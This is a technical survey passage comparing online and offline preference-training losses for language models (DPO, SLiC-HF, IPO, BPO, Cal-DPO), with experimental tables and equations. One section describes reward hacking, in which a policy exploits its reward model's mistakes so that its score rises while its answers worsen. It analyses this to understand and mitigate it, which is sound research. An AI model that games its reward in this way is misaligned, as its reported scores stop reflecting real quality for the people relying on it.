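Tang and colleagues tested whether fresh sampling helps only because it shows the policy a wider variety of answers. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the new policy starts from the same point and sees the same data. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy learned less from the same answers. It did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result.

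Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because the answers in its data are too poor. They generated new pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better answers, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter judge. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, although in theory it should have ended up better than the policy that wrote the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it requires the data to cover every possible answer. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, so that the data resembled what the policy wrote at the start. Making the two answers more different in quality did not compensate for losing this resemblance.

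The gap might also come from accuracy in telling good answers from bad, but a policy's accuracy did not predict how well it wrote. Preference models chose the better answer in 70–90% of their training pairs, while offline policies, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. Online policies ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time, yet they wrote better answers than the offline policies. All the policies became less likely to write the preferred answers in the dataset, especially in the offline runs, so offline training improved the policy's writing only indirectly.

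To test whether contrasting two answers causes the problem, the researchers replaced the loss with plain SFT on the better answer of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but this time shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data, so the advantage came from the answers themselves rather than when the policy saw them. This result is encouraging for hindsight methods, which also rely mainly on supervised losses. HIR, for example, alternates between sampling and learning, and may lose little by sampling less often.

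Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. On two of three datasets, they narrowed the gap between fresh and shuffled data much more. The order of the answers may therefore matter less for today's larger models, though the experiment can't show whether it would eventually stop mattering.

### How the source changes the target

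Calandriello and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the source of the answers matters for the squared loss. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the offline data, and let $P(y \succ \mu)$ be the chance that answer $y$ beats one of its answers. The optimal policies satisfy

$$\text{offline:}\;\; \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta} \qquad\quad \text{online:}\;\; \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$$

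Offline training rewards an answer for beating those in the old data, while online training compares it with the policy's current answers, so the standard rises as the policy improves. The online solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the preferred answer and subject to a KL penalty. At this equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing its strategy alone.

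In the three-answer example from the opening section, suppose the judge always picks the better answer and splits ties evenly. Against answers from the reference model, B wins 75% of the time and C wins 95%, a difference of 20 points. Now suppose that after some training, the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.42 and 0.45. Against this policy's answers, B wins 34% of the time and C wins 77.5%, a difference of 43.5 points. The difference is larger because the policy seldom writes A, which both B and C beat. Fresh answers therefore give the policy a stronger signal to prefer C over B, which it still has to learn.

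This reason doesn't apply to DPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of DPO whether or not the answers are freshly sampled from the model. Any benefit DPO gets from fresh sampling must then come from factors outside the ideal theory.

### The hinge loss on fresh answers

Three groups have trained models online with the hinge loss. All of them used the reference-normalised version, so their results don't directly test the original SLiC-HF loss.

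In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the policy, PaLM 2-XS, generate two answers to each prompt and used a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to choose between them. PaLM 2-XS is the smallest model in the PaLM 2 family. People then compared the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those of a policy trained offline, and scored each summary from 1 to 5.

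| Loss | Online won | Tie | Offline won | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Normalised hinge | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The gap between online and offline training is largest with the hinge loss, but the preference labels also came from different sources. The offline policies were trained on existing human comparisons, and the online ones on labels from a much larger model. When Guo and colleagues replaced that labeler with smaller models, most of the advantage disappeared. In Gemini Pro's evaluation, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with PaLM 2-L as the labeler, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. All three online runs used fresh samples, so much of the gain in the table probably comes from the stronger labeler.

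A policy can beat offline DPO even when its judge is a smaller model. On helpfulness prompts, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on judgments from PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the win rate was 89%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, both online and offline, using the same reward model to label answers and the same number of labelled pairs in every run. The offline pairs came from the SFT model. The table shows how often the reward model scored the policy's answers above the reference text for the prompt, averaged over three runs.

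| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Hinge, offline | 74.0 | 83.6 | 90.1 |
| Hinge, fresh answers | 82.6 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| Hinge, fresh answers and a moving reference | 90.1 | 92.5 | 96.5 |

With the judge held constant, fresh answers added 5 to 9 points. Offline training achieved 72% to 89% of the improvement over SFT that training on fresh answers did. The reward model that graded the policies was also used to train them, so the absolute win rates are probably too high. The offline harmlessness figure has the same mean and spread as IPO's, which may be a copying error.

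The last row shows BPO, the method Xu and colleagues propose. It keeps the policy close to the model that wrote the current batch of answers instead of the original SFT model. On summaries, this improved results nearly as much as fresh sampling had. A fixed, high-quality reference model gave worse results than the moving one, so the quality of the reference doesn't explain the gain. But a moving reference also lets the policy get further from the SFT model over a whole run, and unlike Tang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues didn't compare methods at equal distances from it. BPO was unstable until they trained five sets of add-on weights together and merged them.

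### Online direct losses against reinforcement learning

Calandriello and colleagues compared several direct losses with reinforcement learning when all of them used fresh answers. Their baseline was a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, simpler than PPO. The policies had 770 million parameters, and PaLM 2 judged their summaries of news articles. These are the win rates of the normalised hinge loss:

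| Opponent | Hinge loss won |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient method based on the two-player game | 52.1% |
| DPO | 50.7% |
| IPO-MD, a variant of IPO | 40.6% |
| IPO | 39.2% |

The hinge loss did about as well as DPO and clearly worse than IPO. Its large lead over reinforcement learning is less reliable. The researchers chose the reinforcement learning baseline's settings after 10,000 training steps and then fixed that checkpoint. For every other method, they picked the checkpoint, up to 30,000 steps, that did best against that baseline. The baseline also used a reward model that scored single answers, whereas the direct losses used a preference model that compared pairs.

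DPO and IPO did much better online than offline in the same study, but Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up strongly favoured online methods. The starting policy could already write good summaries, so online training had good answers to use from the start. The online policies also trained on news articles, the kind of text used in the test, while the human preference data came from Reddit.

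Guo and colleagues made a more even comparison by training one policy with reinforcement learning and another with online DPO, both using the same reward model built from AI feedback. The online DPO policy did better, but it won less than 30% of the time against a policy trained by online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging directly.

They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to the human comparisons. The policy learned from fresh answers throughout, yet people scored its summaries 3.38 on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO. Fresh answers evidently don't help much when the judgements of them are poor. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from the data the reward model learned from. Tang and colleagues measured this decline directly in their preference model, whose accuracy fell during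 online training but stayed well above that of the policies.

Neither study found an advantage for reinforcement learning once the direct losses also used fresh answers. So when PPO beats offline methods on single answers to ordinary prompts, the reason is more likely to be the sampling and the judge than the algorithm. This conclusion doesn't extend to long, multi-step tasks, which none of these experiments covered.

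### Is judging easier than writing?

Fresh sampling adds no new human judgements, so it is still puzzling that it helps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this puzzle in a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and point out that passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

The proof uses the link described in the opening section, that every policy implies a reward and every reward has an optimal policy. Suppose the reward model can represent all the rewards that the possible policies imply, and no others. Finding the reward that best fits the comparisons is then the same problem as finding the policy that best fits them, and reinforcement learning only converts that reward into its optimal policy. If training also finds the exact optimum, RLHF and an offline method such as DPO produce the same policy.

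Learning from fresh answers helped in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, who trained Pythia models on the Reddit comparisons using DPO with the same settings online and offline. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same data. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the researchers paired the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the online models' summaries to be better, even though the researchers had spent a long time tuning offline DPO. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

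The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the result, so extra samples do not seem to help merely by making optimisation easier. The gain also remained when all the original training pairs came from the SFT model, which suggests it doesn't depend on a reward model learning from more varied data than a policy can use.

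Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every point. A network may therefore need fewer examples to learn a good judge than a good writer, even if it could represent both. Training the policy against the judge then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple judge.

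Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as reward models, and were also better at picking the best of many samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two cases where judging should be no easier than writing, so the theory predicts no benefit from online training. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, the true reward was word overlap with a reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference and could write a perfect summary by copying it. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline training gave a small one.

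Both predictions succeeded, but the results have other possible explanations. In the first test, two-word summaries leave little for a policy to explore. In the second, the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to help any policy. Theories that attribute the gain to fresh sampling would also predict no benefit from an inaccurate reward model.

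Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data are also hard to explain by the judge's better understanding alone. The shuffled data contained the preference model's judgments of every answer from the online run, so the order of the pairs shouldn't have mattered much, but it mattered a great deal for the contrastive loss. An easily learned judge may explain why labels on fresh answers are useful, but the timing of those answers also affects how much the policy learns from them.

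### How fresh the answers have to be

Online and offline training are the ends of a range. PPO makes several passes over each batch, so some of its data are slightly out of date. SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant samples once, from the SFT model, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies the method as offline. *Semi-online* training falls between online and offline training. The policy generates a set of answers, trains on it for a while, and then generates a new set.

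Tang and colleagues found that training on slightly old answers does little harm. Performance stayed constant when they shuffled the online data a little and fell only when they shuffled it more. Calandriello and colleagues found something similar with IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. IPO beat IPO-MD only 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between runs.

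A single set of samples can provide much of the benefit. When Liu and colleagues used the normalised hinge loss, training on ranked samples from the fixed SFT model worked much better than training on human comparisons for dialogue, but only slightly better for Reddit posts. Such samples may help most when the original data are a poor match for the model. Statistical rejection sampling improved results slightly further on both tasks.

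Rejection sampling becomes less practical as the target moves away from the SFT model. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, it keeps 38% of the answers it draws. With β = 0.1 it keeps 11%, and nearly all of those are C, which the SFT model writes only 10% of the time. If only one in a million answers were good, rejection sampling would discard almost everything, whereas a policy that had already improved would write good answers more often.

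Refreshing the samples once avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues split a fixed number of labels between two rounds, the first on answers from the SFT model and the second on answers from the policy halfway through training. With BPO's version of DPO, the win rate rose from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Sampling at every step gave 89.5% and 93.5%, so one refresh gave about half of the full gain on summaries and three-fifths on helpfulness. The reference model also changed between rounds, so the fresh answers may not account for all of the improvement.

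Two rounds are few enough for people to do the labelling. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before their policy's behaviour visibly changed, far more than one user could judge. The feedback-conditional policy's improvement in mathematics came mostly from its online rounds. It also works in batches, so it could in principle use human comments in this way.

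## What happens when these objectives are pushed hard

With enough training, a policy learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. Experiments show that removing the reward model does not reliably prevent the problem, and that calibration training does not reliably give better answers higher likelihoods, although it is designed to.

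### Exploiting a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward hacking with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which avoided the cost of hiring them. They trained a second, "proxy" reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score followed a different curve for reinforcement learning than for picking the best of many samples, but in both cases the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

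*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives two common explanations for reward hacking. As PPO changes the policy, it produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and some of them get undeservedly high scores. The reward model may also have learned to reward incidental features of good answers. A KL penalty alone does not prevent either problem.

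The same weakness affects any method that relies on a learned judge, including GRPO with a reward model and SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant. Ye and Benton saw it with a reward model trained on scores, and the SLiC-HF paper reports signs of it with the original hinge loss. Automatic checks can be harder to exploit.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Methods that train directly on human comparisons have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar decline. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge loss with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter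 runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate rather than the gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this exact formula.

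The hinge loss performed much like DPO. IPO stayed closer to the reference model, and its largest policy showed little or no over-optimisation. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately. Larger models may therefore be less prone to over-optimisation, but all the models tested were far smaller than current frontier models.

A developer may also get little warning, because within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's log-probability ratios on preference pairs predicted the win rate.

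### How both likelihoods can fall

A preference pair constrains only two of the many possible answers to a prompt. In the three-answer example, two very different policies can therefore satisfy SLiC-HF's hinge loss when the judge prefers C to A. The table compares the two policies and includes their SFT losses.

| | SFT model | Probability moves to C | Probability moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.188 | 0.010 |
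| B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.963 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.512 | 0.027 |
| Hinge loss | 2.79 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT loss with C as the target | 2.30 | 0.67 | 3.61 |
| Good answers overall | 36% | 65% | 51% |

In the last column, C has lost almost three-quarters of its probability, although the judge preferred it. Offline training never samples B, so it gets no signal that B is mediocre. Reinforcement learning would sample B constantly, and an accurate reward model would score it below C.

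*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. According to the paper, it isn't always a problem, but it can be catastrophic even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on held-out data. After DPO, the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers fell on the test set, although some individual answers became more likely.

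When the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, one probable cause is the wording it shares with the rejected answer. Making the rejected answer less likely can also lower the probability of the shared phrases, as Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain in *3D-Properties*. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a single training step raised the likelihood of the preferred answer and its paraphrases but left unrelated answers almost unchanged.

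We should expect some displacement. If the reference model has already trained on the preferred answers, they resemble its own samples. The average of $\log \rho(y_w)$, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, is then close to $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which can't be positive. Moving the policy away from the reference model therefore tends to make the preferred answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this happened and declined only later.

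Yan and colleagues trained a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model with DPO on mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources for the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers became less likely only when the model had written both answers in each pair, and this combination also gave the best results. The decrease was tiny, but the result suggests that making preferred answers more likely should not be a goal in itself.

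### What the SFT term does

SLiC-HF's SFT term distinguishes between the two policies in the table. With C as the target, moving probability to C lowers the SFT loss to 0.67, while moving it to B raises the loss to 3.61. With A as the target, the loss would still be lower for the policy that moves probability to C (1.67 against 4.61), because the other policy makes both A and C unlikely. But training towards A would also work against the judge's preference.

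SLiC-HF's SFT term still contributes a gradient after a pair has reached the margin, and Yan and colleagues show that adding an SFT term helps DPO in a similar way. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, DPO's gradient for the preferred answer shrinks, but the SFT term continues to raise that answer's probability. They also calculate that DPO's gradient for the rejected answer grows without limit. This growth comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the two answers are always equal and opposite.

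Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding an SFT term. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons but disagree about answers outside the data. A cautious developer would choose the policy that does best under an unfavourable one:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(r) \Big\}$$

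The reward function $r$ makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline policy, but it still has to fit the comparisons, because a poor fit raises the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$. $\eta$ controls how pessimistic $r$ is.

Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed reward, finding the best policy is then the usual KL-penalised problem, whose exact solution the opening section gave. Substituting that solution turns the whole objective into

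$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

if the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers. The second term is an SFT loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that, with $N$ preference pairs, the policy falls short of any policy that the data cover well by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the proof, the weight $\eta\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the SFT term matters most when data are scarce.

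The proof covers DPO's logistic loss and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It gives some support for including the SFT term in SLiC-HF but does not prove the same guarantee for a hinge loss.

Results are mixed on whether the SFT term helps. In tests with two series of Zephyr models, GPT-4 preferred the model with the term to the plain DPO model by 56% to 44% and by 54% to 46%. Each test used only 150 examples, so these leads may be due to chance. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Cal-DPO* that adding an SFT loss to DPO lowered Pythia 2.8B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 57.6% to 55.3% on Reddit summaries, and from 59.4% to 55.3% on dialogue. Liu and colleagues gave the term a very small weight (η = 0.005), which may explain part of the difference.

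### When higher likelihood stops helping

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping preferred answers likely improves a model. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on the public UltraFeedback dataset and a larger private one. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each.

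Their hinge loss is closer to the original SLiC-HF loss than the version in the Pythia experiments is. It compares the two answers' likelihoods directly, with a margin of 1. Unlike the original, it averages the log-likelihood over tokens and replaces the SFT term with a penalty that grows as the preferred answer's likelihood falls below its likelihood under the reference model.

A reward model scored answers to 433 prompts from each trained model and from a rival such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the logistic function converted the difference in scores into the trained model's probability of winning. This probability was often highest when the preferred answers had a moderate likelihood. A curve with a single bend fit this relationship with 24 to 26% less error than a straight line. The best models also didn't have the largest gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers. With DPO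 and IPO, very large gaps could accompany worse answers after about 1,000 training steps.

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of lower likelihood to more varied output. On two factual trivia benchmarks, however, models that gave preferred answers higher likelihood scored better, so the best likelihood depends on the task. Adding an SFT loss to DPO mattered only when it changed the likelihoods, and it could push them too high.

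Likelihood alone doesn't show when to stop training, so Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the model's ten most likely next tokens. One sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across those tokens. Suppose the probability is split between two tokens, and training reduces the share of the preferred answer's token from 75% to 50% and then to 12.5%. Entropy rises from 0.81 bits to 1, then falls to 0.54 as the model comes to favour the other token. With DPO and IPO, entropy and quality often began to fall at the same point.

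The hinge loss produced a different warning sign, a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens while entropy kept rising. A developer who watched only entropy would have missed it. As a result of the fall, the model picked unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. These signs still need testing against human judgement, because the main measure of quality came from a reward model.

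### Do trained models rank answers correctly?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much likelihood as the rejected one. They tested four public 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama 2 Chat and a version of Zephyr trained with DPO. On one validation set, the models ranked only 40 to 42% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens raised this to 53 or 54%.

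Perfect training would do far better. If a share $q$ of raters prefer $y_w$, the optimum of both RLHF and DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the reference model's ratio by 58, and an 80% majority by about a million. For a typical β, the four models would then rank 93 to 99% of pairs correctly.

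Real training stops well before this optimum. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With β = 0.1 and a sixfold difference, as between A and C, that threshold is 0.61. If the preferred answer is instead less likely because it has 30 extra tokens, each with probability 0.5, the threshold is 0.12. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

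This is strong evidence that DPO can work without ranking likelihoods correctly. The same is true in principle of the reference-normalised hinge loss. The finding is weaker evidence about the original SLiC-HF loss, which compares likelihoods directly. BRIO's loss does too, and it greatly improved the ranking.

A model that ranks responses more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. They also varied the reference model's weight in the loss, down to zero. At zero, the loss is a logistic version of SLiC-HF's comparison without an SFT term. The two measures moved together more closely when the reference model had more weight. A loss that ignores the reference model can make pairs easier to rank, but it needs another way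 to protect the quality of the text.

### Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues tried to stop likelihood displacement by giving each answer its own target. Their method, Cal-DPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big) + \Big(\log \rho(y_w) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\log \rho(y_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The first term is DPO's loss without β. Relative to the reference model, the squared terms raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the targets are 0.27 for C, up from 0.1, and 0.22 for A, down from 0.6. Lowering C and A together would now increase the loss. At these targets, B would have the remaining 0.51, so the method still doesn't control the probabilities of answers outside the pair.

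Xiao, Yuan and colleagues use "calibration" in yet another sense, to mean matching each log-ratio to the answer's true reward divided by β. When they have only preference pairs, they set the rewards to ½ and −½, so a narrow preference gets the same targets as a strong one. The targets also leave out the normalising term $Z(x)$, which the exact optimum includes.

The table compares versions of Zephyr 7B trained on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, IFEval tests instruction-following, and ARC contains science questions.

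| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.1 | 3.2 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 61.3 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 12.5 | 55.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 63.2 |

DPO lowered the model's score on school mathematics, while training with Cal-DPO instead raised it above the starting score. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is especially harmful in mathematics, where the preferred answer is usually the correct one. SLiC's high mathematics score complicates this explanation, because Xiao and colleagues say its loss has the same flaw as DPO's. They also added their squared terms to the reference-normalised hinge loss, and the resulting method, Cal-SLiC, did better than the hinge loss alone on Anthropic's dialogue data.

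### Length

A loss on whole-answer likelihoods may favour longer answers, as results from SLiC-HF's direct variant suggested. RRHF counters this by dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, and Shi and colleagues did the same for their hinge loss because the division improved performance. SimPO, a 2024 method, combines this division with a target margin and uses no reference model.

However, models don't sample from length-adjusted likelihoods. Suppose a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token and a 30-token answer has 0.6. The longer answer has the higher average, but the model is about four times as likely to write the shorter one. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that ranking accuracy after length adjustment may mean little in practice. Length adjustment doesn't prevent likelihoods from collapsing either. According to Yan and colleagues, SimPO can make the likelihood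 of rejected answers drop rapidly at its usual settings.

Length also affects evaluation, because judges often favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one that corrects for this bias. The table shows both for one series of models from experiments by Liu, Lu and colleagues.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.7 | 7.2 |
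| DPO | 17.3 | 21.2 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 21.0 | 23.3 |

Controlling for length reduces the SFT term's advantage from 3.7 points to 2.1, so longer answers probably account for part of the advantage. DPO still leads SFT by a large margin. In the other series, the SFT term added less than 0.2 points by either measure.

Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO when training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its win rate still rose and then fell as it moved away from the reference model, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. They also found that log-ratios correlated more strongly with length in small models than in large ones. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the likelihood of preferred answers and the length of the model's output, so the decline they observed probably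 has other causes.

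## What independent comparisons found

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the tests and know best how to tune it, which can affect how it compares with other methods. For example, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and reported in *KTO* that it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. But when Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used both methods as baselines in *SimPO*, KTO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups.

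Meng and colleagues were promoting their own method, so their paper is a poor guide to how good that method is. It is a better guide to how KTO compares with DPO, because they had no stake in which of the two did better. Most outside evidence on Chain of Hindsight (CoH) and SLiC-HF also comes from papers promoting other methods.

### Chain of Hindsight as a baseline

No outside group appears to have tested Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) against PPO or any other online method. CoH has had one such test. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with CoH, PPO and several other methods. Their own method, PRO, learns from a ranking of $n$ answers:

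$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s(y^k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s(y^i)}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $y^1$ is the best answer and $s(y)$ is an answer's average log-likelihood per token. The loss first pushes the best answer above all the others, then the second-best above those that remain, and so on.

The table shows the average score from a reward model separate from the one used in training. For the last two columns, the researchers added a third answer to each pair, written by Alpaca or ChatGPT.

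| Method | Original pairs | With Alpaca's answers | With ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| PPO | 48.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| CoH | 45.0 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

CoH came last in every column, behind even SFT. With the original pairs, most of its gap with SFT came from the harmlessness data, where it scored 45.5, against 56.0 for SFT and 51.2 for LLaMA with no further training. On the three helpfulness subsets, it trailed SFT by only 0.5 to 2.3 points. Many rejected answers in harmlessness data are harmful, and CoH may have taught the model to write some of them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

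This contradicts the human ratings in the original CoH paper, where CoH beat both SFT and PPO on dialogue. The two studies used different base models and different judges. Human raters in the newer study compared only PRO's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, and they rated 56% of the comparisons as ties, while GPT-4 rated 4% as ties. When trained on the original pairs, CoH had the highest word overlap with the dataset's answers, so it had learned something from them.

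The PPO run was weak. It improved on SFT by only 0.1 points with the original pairs and scored below it with the longer rankings. The main text gives training settings for PRO and refers readers to the code for further details. Losing to a weak PPO run counts against CoH, but it doesn't show how CoH would compare with a good one.

### Labels and scores in the prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional SFT, the simpler relative of CoH that labels single answers, with a version of SLiC, an offline form of PPO, and DPO. They trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the targets that SFT would have used.

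The offline PPO baseline applied PPO's clipped objective to the fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. Its results therefore don't show how PPO performs when it trains on newly generated answers.

DPO and offline PPO did at least as well as conditional SFT and SLiC at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only the two largest Llama models, trained with DPO or offline PPO, matched the SFT targets. None of the methods improved much on SFT in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

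Conditional SFT and offline PPO used the same judgments of the answers, so the difference between them is in how each loss uses a bad answer. Offline PPO makes the bad answer less likely, while conditional SFT only teaches the model to give it when asked for a bad answer. HIR's labels have the same limitation.

However, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method, although they found that the learning rate affected performance more than any other setting. This may have hurt conditional SFT most, since Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT, 40 times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues cite for DPO at 8 billion parameters. The comparison also bore on Ethayarajh and colleagues' own theory. They argue that a good loss function should score answers relative to a reference point, as people judge gains and losses, and by their definition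 DPO and PPO do this while conditional SFT and SLiC don't.

SteerLM, a method from NVIDIA, puts scores in the prompt instead of a verdict. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* (2024), a reward model rates each training answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The policy learns to write the answer given the prompt and these scores. To get a good answer after training, the user asks for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity.

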